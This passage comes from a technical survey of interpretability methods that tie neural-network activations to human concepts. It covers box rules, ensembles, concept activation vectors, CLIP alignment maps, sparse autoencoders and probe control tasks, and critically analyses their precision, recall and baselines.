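| Heading away | 65.0% | 62.2% | 90.6% | 3 |

Several of these rules are short. Three clauses about single neurons are enough to find 69% of the images with a shadow, with no false positives in the test half, even though TaxiNet's task doesn't require it to report shadows.

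The precision figures are hard to judge without knowing how common each concept is, because a rule that matched images at random would have a precision equal to the concept's share of the images. The "present" rule for the centre-line matched 1,822 of the 2,000 test images. If 93% of those matches are correct and the rule misses no image with a centre-line, about 85% of the images have one, and the rule's 93% precision is only eight percentage points better than chance.

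The same estimate makes the perfect precision of "centre-line absent" seem unreliable, because it is based on so few images. If 15% of the 225 validation images (about 34) lack a centre-line, a recall of 12% means that the rule found about four of them.

The rule for "no skid marks" made no correct matches in the test images. Formica and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, because only five training images satisfied the rule. With so few examples, a decision tree can easily find a meaningless split. In a layer of 100 neurons, 225 images allow up to 22,400 first splits (224 gaps between sorted values for each neuron), and some of them will isolate a handful of images by accident.

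The failure of the "position on" rule is more puzzling. Only 13.5% of the images that matched it had the aircraft on the centre-line. But TaxiNet was built to estimate the distance from the centre-line, and its average error was 0.37 metres. Its last layers therefore almost certainly contain the information, but the tree did not produce a good rule from it.

The second case was the YOLOv4-Tiny street-scene detector, with 2,000 images for extraction and another 2,000 for validation. Layer 28 has 798,720 neurons, but the rules needed only 10 to 29 clauses. They were noticeably less accurate than the best runway rules:

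| Concept | Precision, present | Recall, present | Precision, absent | Recall, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 70% | 35% | 77% | 22% |
| Pedestrian moving | 72% | 29% | 74% | 29% |
| Vehicle | 91% | 59% | 69% | 31% |
| Vehicle parked | 71% | 20% | 70% | 32% |

If the rules for a concept's presence and absence both matched images at random, their precisions would add up to about 100%, because every image either has the concept or lacks it. Here the sums range from 141% to 160%, so the rules do better than chance. Every rule was 100% precise on the images it was derived from, but most are wrong on more than a quarter of the new images they match. An engineer could use such a rule to collect candidate images for a person to check, but it would be a poor substitute for "pedestrian" in a safety requirement.

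In May 2023, the publisher issued a correction to the chapter that reported both case studies. It fixes authors' affiliations and the spelling of one author's name but does not change the results.

### The replication, and what it tests

Formica and colleagues could not rerun the original experiments because the TaxiNet benchmark belongs to Boeing, and the retrained street-scene detector, the selection of 4,000 images and the code are not public. They instead adapted Prophecy into their own version of FGA and applied it to two public data sets, so their study tests the method rather than the original results.

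One data set was MNIST, with the ten digits and four groups of digits as concepts. The other contains 374 microscope images of three types of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system: chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL), follicular lymphoma (FL) and mantle cell lymphoma (MCL). The concepts were the three types and the three possible pairs of types. The networks classify patches of 36 by 36 pixels, and each image yields 1,376 overlapping patches. These are the averages for the best rules in all four cases:

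| Data | Test precision | Test recall | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

Formica and colleagues conclude that their results confirm that the method is mature. The improvement in precision is striking, but the replication's concepts are much easier than "shadow" or "skid marks". The network was trained to separate digits or types of lymphoma, and each concept is one of those classes or a union of them. The experiments therefore don't show whether FGA can find a property that the network was never trained to recognize.

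Some of the MNIST rules come close to restating the network's answer. At least eight of the 14 use the last dense layer, whose ten neurons hold the network's scores for the ten digits. For example, the rule for the digit 3 first requires the score for 3 to exceed 7.00. If a network is right at least 96% of the time, images with a high score for 3 should almost always be threes.

The rule for "9 and 6" may well be a second rule for 6, with almost no nines among its matches. It begins by requiring that the score for 6 exceed 5.59, and its recall is 36%. The separate rule for 6 would have similar recall on "9 and 6", because it finds 77% of the sixes, which is about 38% of sixes and nines together. If so, the precision of the "9 and 6" rule would still be excellent, because every 6 counts as a correct match, but an engineer who read it as a detector for a shape that 6 and 9 share would be mistaken.

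The lymphoma concepts have a similar problem. Since there are only three types, "CLL or FL" means the same as "not MCL". The data set also gives diagnoses only for whole images, and some patches may show no sign of the disease. Formica and colleagues therefore kept only patches that a network from the original lymphoma study scored above 95%. This reduced the number of patches from 514,624 to 442,398 and removed the ambiguous ones, where rules would be most likely to fail. The reported precision therefore applies only to patches that a closely related network already classified with high confidence.

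Before fitting the trees, they also removed images that the network misclassified. This mattered little on MNIST. Formica and colleagues (2026) kept the misclassified images and got nearly the same average precision (99.7%) and recall (59.6%).

### Why recall varies so much

The replication also compared networks, and this comparison answers part of the objection about output scores. In two of the digit networks, the trees had access only to hidden layers, and their rules were just as precise and had higher recall:

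| Network | Layers searched | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first network | 128 hidden neurons; 10 digit scores | 99.6% | 60.3% |
| MNIST, second network | Hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons | 99.8% | 76.4% |
| MNIST, LeNet5 | Hidden layers of 120 and 84 neurons | 99.6% | 82.3% |
| Lymphoma, first network | Two dense layers | 99.4% | 46.1% |
| Lymphoma, second network | Two dense layers | 99.6% | 84.0% |

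The second lymphoma network adds two steps after each dense layer of the first. One replaces negative activations with zero, and the other randomly switches off some neurons during training. Recall rose by 38 percentage points, but because both steps were added together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

Formica and colleagues then trained LeNet5 seven times, each time leaving out a different seventh of the images. Average test recall ranged from 74.9% to 85.4%, while precision stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%. For the second lymphoma network, five such runs gave recalls between 67.4% and 90.1%. LeNet5 and the second digit network differ in recall by about six points, which is less than the spread between LeNet5's own runs, so the difference is weak evidence about which architecture is better. The first digit network's recall of 60.3% is well below LeNet5's range.

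Results for individual concepts vary even more. When the team had to retrain LeNet5 for a later experiment because the server had an older version of the training software, recall rose from 50% to 71% for "circle" and from 75% to 93% for "2 and 7". An engineer who retrains a network therefore has to extract and validate the rules again, even if the architecture and task stay the same.

To study the choice of concept, the researchers tried all 375 groups of two, three or four digits. The best group was 0 and 6, with a test recall of 97.9%, followed by 4 and 9 at 96.2%. None of the four groups they had chosen for visual similarity made the top ten, so they infer that the network's reasoning doesn't follow human reasoning. The evidence is mixed, since many people would also say 0 resembles 6, 4 resembles 9 and 1 resembles 7 (another pair in the top ten). The pair 1 and 6 is better evidence,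 with a recall of 93.8% compared with 87.8% for 9 and 6, which look more alike.

In all these experiments, precision barely moved. This is partly because FGA selects for purity and lets recall fall wherever it may.

### Joining rules into ensembles

FGA keeps only one of a tree's rules for a concept. Ensembles-based FGA (EFGA), which Formica and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps several and counts the concept as present if an input satisfies any of them.

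They prove that the recall of an ensemble is exactly the sum of the recalls of its rules. An input follows only one path from the root of a tree to a leaf, so it can satisfy at most one of the tree's rules, and no true positive counts twice. If P is the number of inputs with the concept and TP_i is the number of them that satisfy rule i, then

recall of the ensemble = (TP₁ + … + TP_n) / P = recall₁ + … + recall_n

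Recalls can be added only for rules from a single tree. Rules from two different layers could match the same image, so adding their recalls would count it twice. EFGA therefore builds each ensemble from the rules of one layer.

The ensemble's precision is the average of the rules' precisions, weighted by the number of inputs that match each rule. It can't be lower than the precision of the worst rule, but it is usually lower than that of the best one.

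The engineer can take a fixed number of rules, add rules until training recall reaches a target, or take every rule with above-average recall. Taking the ten rules with the highest training recall gave these results:

| Network | Recall, one rule | Recall, ten rules | Precision, one rule | Precision, ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first network | 59.6% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Lymphoma, first network | 53.9% | 84.7% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
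| Lymphoma, second network | 88.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.2% |

Formica and colleagues call the loss in precision on the first two networks negligible. It probably is for collecting images, but for a monitor in a safety-critical system, the error rate may be a more useful measure. On MNIST, the share of wrong matches rises from about 3 in 1,000 to about 12 in 1,000. On the second lymphoma network, precision for CLL fell by more than the average, from 99.6% to 93.5%.

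The gains are largest for groups of digits. Recall for "line" rose from 28% to 85%, while recall for the digit 1 rose from 89% to 97%. This is consistent with images of 1, 4 and 7 occupying separate regions of the latent space. A single box can cover one region but rarely all three, whereas an ensemble can give each region its own box. The result also suggests that the network has no single representation of "line" at that layer, only representations of the digits that contain a line.

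Higher recall makes rules longer. On MNIST, raising the target for training recall to 95% increased the average rule length from about 20 clauses to about 780, which is too long to be useful as an explanation. Using ten rules per concept kept the average below 200. For the second lymphoma network, about 11 clauses were enough for 96% recall.

The process reaches its limit when all the rules for "present" are joined. In these experiments that would restore the complete decision tree, because every leaf was pure. EFGA lets the engineer choose a point between FGA and the full tree.

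### What boxes miss

In a very wide layer, a box can be pure on the training images and still carry no information. Gopinath and colleagues tested this kind of setting in 2025 with CLIP, a vision-language model, recording 263,168 activations for each of 497 photographs of cars and trucks. Their trees predicted whether CLIP would classify a photograph correctly, rather than whether it contained a concept, but the search for boxes is the same.

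The best rule for "correct" set bounds on the activations of six neurons and matched 277 training images, all of which CLIP had classified correctly. On held-out images it had 67.0% precision and 69.0% recall. The published percentages imply that the held-out set contained 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, so random matching would have a precision of 67.1%. The best rule for "incorrect" was right in four of 11 cases (36%), compared with 33% for random matching. Gopinath and colleagues say that the rules show potential, but their precision looks close to chance.

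More data or fewer neurons would reduce that problem, but the shape of the box is a limitation even with unlimited data. A box works well if one neuron tracks the concept, since a single bound then separates images with the concept from those without it. It also suits concepts that require several neurons to be high at once, or one neuron to stay within a range. It works badly if the concept depends on a sum over many neurons, none of which is decisive.

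A simple calculation shows how badly. Suppose that n neurons independently take values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the concept is present when their average exceeds one half. A linear probe with equal weights captures this exactly. A pure box has to keep the average above one half even at its lowest corner, and the largest box that does so requires every neuron to exceed one half. This box contains (1/2)ⁿ of all inputs, while half of all inputs have the concept:

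best recall of one pure box = (1/2)ⁿ / (1/2) = (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

The best recall is 50% with two neurons, about 6% with five, and 0.2% with ten. Joining boxes helps because many small boxes can approximate a slanted boundary in steps, but the number of clauses grows quickly.

Real activations are rarely independent, so boxes are more useful than the calculation suggests. If ten neurons rise and fall together, a bound on one of them excludes nearly the same inputs as bounds on all ten. The rules for single digits have recalls between 50% and 95%, so those concepts can't be spread evenly over many independent neurons. But the experiment with rotated latent spaces showed that a network can carry the same information in a form where single neurons mean little.

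The same geometry may explain the failure of "position on" in TaxiNet. If the output layer is linear, as is usual for a network that estimates quantities, the estimated distance from the centre-line is a weighted sum of the activations of the ten neurons before it. "Left" is then everything on one side of a plane in latent space, where a large box can fit, while "on" is a thin slice between two parallel planes. If the slice runs diagonally to the axes, only a small box can fit inside it, and a larger one extends into "left" and "right". Unbalanced data could also have caused the failure, and nobody has tested which explanation is right.

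A condition on a weighted sum of neurons would describe both regions directly. Gopinath and colleagues left such conditions to future work in 2019, and the 2025 version of Prophecy still bounds each neuron separately.

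## What other ways tie activations to concepts?

FGA starts from a concept and searches for neurons whose activations reveal it. Other methods start from a neuron and search for a concept that fits, use a weighted sum of a whole layer's activations, use the vocabulary of a vision-language model, or have an algorithm propose the concepts. They differ mainly in how much labelling they require and whether they produce a condition that a program can check on a new input.

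### Naming single units

The overlap measure that Bau and colleagues used to count detectors, IoU (shared area divided by combined area), also determines each unit's name. A unit gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that value is above the cut-off. This requires images in which someone has outlined every concept on the list.

A single concept name often describes a unit poorly. Lee and colleagues describe an extension that allows logical combinations, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Combining names can raise the IoU. For example, suppose a unit highlights an area of 100. Water covers an area of 100, with 50 inside the highlighted region, and rivers, which are labeled separately from water, cover 60, with 40 inside. Water alone scores 50/150 and rivers alone score 40/120, both 0.33, while "water OR river" scores 90/170, or 0.53. However, a search over combinations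 also includes every single name, so its best score can never be lower than that of a search over names alone. A higher IoU is therefore weak evidence that the unit detects that particular combination.

Other extensions reduce the labelling. MILAN describes a unit in a phrase. It takes the image regions E that activate the unit most strongly and looks for the description d that maximises

log P(d | E) − log P(d)

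The second term penalises descriptions such as "an object", which are likely for almost any region. CLIP-Dissect, which needs no outlines, takes the images that activate a unit most and uses CLIP to pick the best match from the 20,000 most common English words.

Both of these explain one neural network with the help of another. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, use logical reasoning instead. They trained a classifier to recognise ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers, and set out to name the 64 neurons in a dense layer near its output. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its peak and those that activated it to at most 20%. The images came with lists of the objects in them, which the researchers matched to a hierarchy of about two million classes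 derived from Wikipedia. A program then searched the hierarchy for a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the strongly activating images and not the others. It ranks candidates by

coverage = (strong images that fit the label + weak images that don't) / all images in both groups

The program's proposed label for one neuron was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 99.4%. To test the label, Dalal and colleagues searched for it on Google Images and ran 186 of the results through the network. The neuron activated for 88.7% of them, compared with 28.9% of the images retrieved for other labels. They count a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activate the neuron, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary.

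The test on new images was essential, because coverage was at least 96% for all 50 neurons that activated at all, but only 20 labels passed. "Paper_towels, jar" had a coverage of 99.9%, yet none of its 87 test images activated the neuron. Coverage was probably so high because few images activate a neuron strongly. If 10 images activate it strongly and 990 weakly, a label that fits none of them has a coverage of 99%.

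In the same test, CLIP-Dissect produced eight confirmed labels, and the language model GPT-4, which received the object lists as text, produced 27. But many of GPT-4's labels are "Bedroom", "Kitchen" or "Street Scene", which nearly repeat the classes the network learned to output. Such labels should be easy to confirm in a layer this close to the output, and they are less informative to an engineer than "cross_walk" or "night_table".

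The 80% criterion also doesn't measure how often other images activate the neuron. "Building" passed because 89% of building images activated its neuron, but 72% of other images did too. Dalal and colleagues add error margins, which give the share of images without the concept that activate the neuron above a given threshold. For "cross_walk", this share is 28% for any activation, 7% above a fifth of the peak and 0.5% above three-fifths. The stricter thresholds must also miss more crosswalks.

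Combining neurons also helped. Two neurons respond to pillows, and each exceeds a fifth of its peak activation on about a quarter of the images not labeled "pillow". Both do so on only 10% of those images. If information about pillows is spread over several neurons, it makes sense to read them together.

### Directions from labelled examples

Kim and colleagues do this with a linear probe. The analyst collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images for contrast. As few as 30 images from a search engine were enough for some of their experiments. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations z at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. Its decision boundary has the form

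v · z + b = 0

The vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped images. Kim and colleagues call it a concept activation vector (CAV). A CAV gives each neuron a weight, so it can represent concepts that depend on the summed activations of many neurons, which a single box captures badly.

Both the random images and chance influence where the boundary lies. Lee and colleagues mention a variant for detecting abusive language that avoids this by using the average activation of the positive examples as the concept direction.

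An example with two neurons shows the calculation. Suppose images with stripes form a round cloud centred on (5, 3), and images without stripes form an equally wide one centred on (1, 0). The best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the centres, which runs in the direction (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives

v = (0.8, 0.6)

The projection v · z is 5.8 at the centre of the striped cloud and 0.8 at the centre of the other cloud, so the halfway value of 3.3 would be a natural threshold for "striped".

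Kim and colleagues use the direction to measure how sensitive a prediction is to the concept. If h is the score that the head assigns to a class, the sensitivity for an image x is the rate at which h changes when its embedding moves a tiny step along v:

S(x) = ∇h(z) · v

In the example, let the head compute the score for "zebra" as

h(z) = 2 · max(0, z₁ − 2) − z₂

If z₁ is above 2, the gradient is (2, −1) and the sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0. If z₁ is below 2, the gradient is (0, −1) and the sensitivity is −0.6. A little more stripiness therefore raises the zebra score for some images and lowers it for others.

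The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") summarises a whole class:

TCAV = (images of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images of the class)

If eight out of ten zebra photographs have z₁ above 2, the score is 0.8. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so an image with a sensitivity of 0.001 contributes as much as one with a sensitivity of 10. Kim and colleagues note that an analyst could use the magnitude instead.

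If the head is a single linear layer, as in ResNet18 split before its last layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The sensitivity itself is then more informative. Zhou and colleagues, in work that Lee and colleagues survey, rewrite the linear layer's weights for a class as a sum of concept directions with positive coefficients. Each coefficient indicates how much its concept contributes to the class.

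Any two sets of images yield a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random images each time. They accept a concept as relevant to a class only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes the test slightly differently, as a comparison with the scores of "concepts" made from random examples.

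On two widely used photograph classifiers, the scores matched common sense in several cases. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, although neither red nor stripes was a class in the networks' training. A direction also reflects whatever its example images have in common. When the researchers learned a direction from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort images of stripes, the top three all showed pinstripes.

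Related concepts often have similar directions. An analyst who wants to know whether hair is brown or black can train the classifier to separate images of brown hair from images of black hair, instead of from random images. Kim and colleagues call the resulting direction a relative CAV. Projecting an embedding onto it shows which of the two concepts fits better.

### Borrowing CLIP's vocabulary

Every new concept direction requires a new set of example images. CLIP provides a way around this. It has an image encoder and a text encoder that share a latent space, and its training gives an image and its caption embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

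cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

CLIP's latent space is not the latent space of the network under examination, so an engineer needs a translation between them. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, showed that a surprisingly simple one works. They run the same N images through both encoders and fit an alignment map r(z) = Mz + d by least squares, choosing the matrix M and the vector d that minimise

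(1/N) Σₓ ‖M · encoder(x) + d − CLIP(x)‖²

The images need no labels. Moayeri and colleagues restrict the map to this affine form because a more flexible map might change the meaning of what it translates.

The text encoder supplies the concepts. Mangal and colleagues insert a word such as "metallic" into about 70 caption templates, among them "a blurry photo of a …" and "a photo containing a … object". They average the resulting embeddings t₁, …, t_K and score an image by its similarity to the average:

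c = (t₁ + … + t_K) / K

score(x, concept) = cos(r(encoder(x)), c)

For example, if the mapped embedding is (3, 4) and the directions for "wheels" and "ears" are (0, 1) and (1, 0), then "wheels" scores 0.8 and "ears" scores 0.6. Once the map exists, you can add a concept by writing a word.

Moayeri and colleagues computed such scores with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and compared them with people's attribute labels on RIVAL10, the ten-class data set that Mangal and colleagues later used. The average AUROC was 0.8, meaning that an image with an attribute scored higher than an image without it about 80% of the time. The scores are good enough to rank images, but a yes-or-no detector built on them would make many mistakes.

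The quality also depends on the concept. The networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested beat CLIP itself at naming colours in most cases, but most were barely better than chance at recognising digits. The researchers suggest that training on ImageNet does little to teach a network to tell digits apart. An engineer should want the map to give low scores to concepts that the network hasn't learned.

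Mangal and colleagues applied the method to ResNet18 with 18 concepts. Their map has an R² of 0.786 on test images, so it predicts about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings from ResNet18's. Hu and colleagues later fitted a map from an earlier layer of the same network and got 0.749. These are high values for an affine map between two networks trained so differently, but we can't tell from R² whether the remaining variation is irrelevant detail or contains one of the 18 concepts.

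The researchers therefore tested the concepts themselves, using strength predicates such as "wheels > ears", which holds for an image if "wheels" scores higher than "ears". They called a concept relevant to a class if annotators had marked it in more than 70% of the class's training images, and they expected every relevant concept to outscore every irrelevant one. Trucks have six relevant concepts and 12 irrelevant ones, which gives 72 predicates, and the ten classes together have 522. The satisfaction rate of a predicate is the share of a class's test images for which it holds, ideally 100%.

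For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for predicates with "text", which is on the list because trucks often carry lettering. The other classes showed a similar pattern. So did CLIP's own embeddings when Mangal and colleagues scored them without the map, so neither the map nor ResNet18 can be the only cause of the weakness. It may be related to the trouble Moayeri and colleagues had with digits, on which CLIP also did poorly, though noticing lettering is easier than reading it.

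"Consistently high" still allows many exceptions. For the proofs they attempted, Mangal and colleagues kept only predicates that held for more than 95% of the training images. With CLIP's own embeddings, this apparently left 37 of the 72 truck predicates and 32 of the 45 car predicates. At most 12 of the 35 missing truck predicates can have "text" as the relevant concept, so predicates for other concepts must also fall short of 95%. Hu and colleagues found, for example, that with the ResNet18 map, "metallic > tail" often failed even on trucks that the network classified correctly.

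A comparison between two concepts also gives a result when neither is in the image. Hu and colleagues found that "tail > beak" held for most images of trucks. They suggest that other content in the images or dependencies between concepts may be responsible. How meaningful a strength predicate is depends on which two concepts it compares, and it can't replace a detector for either one.

Some images show that the two latent spaces are imperfectly aligned, as Mangal and colleagues point out. In one, CLIP correctly classified a plane, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship. When they passed ResNet18's embedding through the map and applied CLIP's classifier to the result, the output was also "ship". In another, CLIP correctly classified a ship, but ResNet18 and the mapped embedding both gave "frog". These cases are also mildly reassuring, because the mapped embedding reproduced ResNet18's mistakes,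 as it should if it reflects what ResNet18 represents.

There is a close connection between strength predicates and relative CAVs. Both sides of a comparison such as "wheels > ears" divide by the length of the mapped embedding, so that length cancels. If w and e are the concept vectors for "wheels" and "ears", each divided by its own length, the predicate holds when

(Mz + d) · (w − e) > 0

This is a condition on a weighted sum of ResNet18's activations, with weights Mᵀ(w − e). The method therefore yields a direction from "ears" to "wheels" in ResNet18's latent space, much like a relative CAV, but the evidence for its meaning comes from CLIP rather than from labelled examples.

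### Finding concepts without a list

The methods so far need someone to supply the concepts, or at least a vocabulary, and that person may miss the ones that matter. ACE, a method from 2019, extracts candidate concepts from images of a single class. It cuts each image into segments at several resolutions, runs the segments through the network, and clusters them by their activations. The clustering uses k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. For a class such as police vans, one cluster might contain mostly wheels and another mostly lettering. TCAV then uses each cluster as a set of examples and scores how much that cluster matters to the class. A person has to look at the clusters to name them.

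Clustering puts each segment into exactly one group, which is awkward if a segment shows two things. CRAFT, from 2022, factorises the activations instead. It collects the activations of many image crops in a table A, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

A ≈ U W

Each row of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Suppose a crop of a wheel produces the activations (2, 0, 4), a crop of a window produces (0, 3, 3), and a crop with both produces (2, 3, 7). All three are weighted sums of the directions (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and the third is twice the first direction plus three times the second. K-means would have to put the third crop with the wheels, with the windows, or in a group of its own.

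A list of discovered concepts may be incomplete. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores yet together explain very little of a network's predictions. A concept can also matter a lot without a high score. If the output depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present, strengthening one of them raises the class score for some images and lowers it for others. If the two effects are about equally common, the TCAV score is near 0.5, as it would be for an irrelevant concept. The paper therefore adds a completeness score, which measures how fully a set of concepts explains the predictions.

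Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) pursue the same goal as factorisation, usually with far more concepts. An encoder E turns an embedding z into a long list of amounts a, and a decoder D tries to rebuild z from them:

a = max(0, Ez + b)

ẑ = Da + c

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on large amounts,

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

so that only a few of the many units are active for any input. Each column of D is a direction in the original latent space. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest amounts.

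Training an SAE requires no labels, but its units come without names, which is why the 2025 study of vision transformers involved so much labelling by hand. An engineer with a requirement about centre-lines would have to search the SAE's units for a match, which may not exist.

Much of the recent work tries to share a dictionary between models. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two such methods. Universal Sparse Autoencoders (2025) trains an encoder and a decoder for each model. Each training step picks one model at random and encodes its activations into the shared list of amounts, from which each decoder reconstructs its own model's activations. SPARC (2026) adds a rule that the same units must be active for every model.

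If the shared units kept their meaning, an engineer could name them once and reuse the names for a different network. This would be useful because concept rules changed so much when Formica and colleagues retrained a network. However, the 2026 paper argues that existing methods at best match concepts by their position in the list, while every model has its own version of each concept and needs its own encoder and decoder.

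### How the methods compare with box rules

Provers work most easily with conditions that are linear in the activations. A bound on one neuron and a threshold on a weighted sum are both linear, so several of these methods are as suitable for automatic checking as FGA's boxes. The TCAV score isn't such a condition because it describes a whole set of images, but the direction used to compute it can provide one.

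| Method | Labels needed | Form of output | Suitability for automatic checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box rules (FGA) | Images with and without each concept | Lower and upper bounds on several neurons | Good: every bound is linear |
| Unit labelling | Outlined concepts, object lists, or only a vocabulary if CLIP does the matching | A name for each unit | Easy to encode as one bound, but many units also respond to other things |
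| Concept directions | Images with each concept, plus random or contrasting images | A weight for each neuron; a TCAV score for each class | Good for a threshold on the weighted sum; the TCAV score is not a condition on an input |
| Alignment map to CLIP | None for individual images; a list of concepts and captions | A score for each concept; strength predicates | Good: strength predicates are linear, but their meaning depends on CLIP and the map |
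| Clustering and factorisation (ACE, CRAFT) | None to find the concepts; people name them afterwards | Groups of image segments, or directions with amounts | Limited: the concepts describe parts of images, and factorisation needs a new calculation for each input |
| Sparse autoencoders | None for training; people or another model name the units | A large dictionary of directions | Good for a unit with a simple threshold, once someone has established what it means; harder if only the k largest amounts count |

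## How can one tell whether the network uses a concept?

Most of these methods can produce a "wheels" score for a network that recognises trucks. An engineer might use this score to support three different claims. The first is that the network's activations predict well whether a photograph shows wheels. The second is that the score tracks wheels rather than something that usually appears with them, such as asphalt or a truck's outline. The third is that the network uses the concept of wheels, so its output depends on it.

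Three toy networks show that one of the claims can be true while another is false. Let neuron t be 1 for trucks and 0 for everything else, b be 1 for a box-shaped body, and w be 1 for visible wheels.

| Activations at the chosen layer | Truck score | Wheels predictable? | Score tracks wheels? | Head uses wheels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | Yes, if most trucks show wheels | No | No |
| b and w | 2b | Yes | Yes | No |
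| b and w | b + w | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column applies only to the layers after the cut. In the network with only t, earlier layers may well have used wheels to compute t.

### When the class does all the work

Suppose 500 of 1,000 test photographs show trucks, and wheels are visible in 475 of the truck photographs and 10 of the others. A probe on the first toy network can output "wheels" whenever t is 1. It is then correct for 475 truck photographs and 490 others, so its accuracy is 96.5%, its precision 95% and its recall 98%. The probe scores this well even though the embedding contains no information about wheels beyond the class.

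The engineer can expose the problem by checking within a single class, comparing trucks with visible wheels to trucks whose wheels are hidden by grass or the edge of the picture. The score based on t is the same for all these trucks, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, compared with 0.97 over all 1,000 photographs.

A score that passes this check may still not indicate whether wheels are visible. Trucks with hidden wheels may more often face the camera, or be harder to recognise as trucks, and the score could reflect either difference. Comparing trucks with similar viewpoints and similar truck scores would rule out both explanations.

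*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a closely related check to language models. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a chain of reasoning into another run will lead to success. Copying early states succeeds more often, so a probe might detect only a state's position in the chain. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they detect more than position.

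This objection applies particularly to concept scores borrowed from CLIP, because the alignment map can supply information that the network lacks. If the encoder output only the class, the best affine map would send every truck to the average CLIP embedding of the training photographs of trucks. That average is probably closer to "wheels" than to "ears", because CLIP's embeddings reflect the wheels in the photographs. The strength predicate "wheels > ears" would then hold for every truck that the encoder recognises, even though the network does not represent wheels at that layer.

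High satisfaction rates, such as those Mangal and colleagues found for many truck predicates, are therefore weak evidence that ResNet18 represents the concepts. The map's high R² should also be compared with a baseline. A map given only the ten class labels would predict some of the variation in CLIP's embeddings, so only the improvement over that map could reflect anything more specific than class. A within-class check would be easy because the data set already has attribute labels for individual images.

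### Control tasks for probes

A flexible probe can succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* using ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from these numbers, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag.

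selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gains a tenth of a percentage point on the real task but memorises far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity and accuracy can also favour different layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer benefit more from the word's identity.

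In the truck example, the class corresponds to the word. An engineer would label whole classes at random, say ships, frogs and trucks as "present" and the rest as "absent", and train the same kind of probe. Near the output, where the classes are well separated, that probe would probably do about as well as the one for wheels. The accuracy for wheels would then be no better than a probe could achieve from the class alone.

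A probe that detects asphalt instead of wheels could have high selectivity too, by doing well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Selectivity also can't show that the network uses what the probe detects, because the head takes no part in a control task.

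Researchers also disagree about the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so a probe that only memorises words is the best model for that task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built by prompting the language model reached 74.5% accuracy on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain anything that helps predict random labels. Selectivity is probably most reliable for comparing probes of the same type.

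### Do neuron labels survive new images?

Testing a neuron's label on new images is a more direct way to check whether the neuron tracks that concept. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates this for neurons in the layer before the output. The method keeps neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to most, clusters the image regions that activate them most, and uses CLIP to choose phrases for each cluster. A text-to-image generator then makes pictures of each phrase. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

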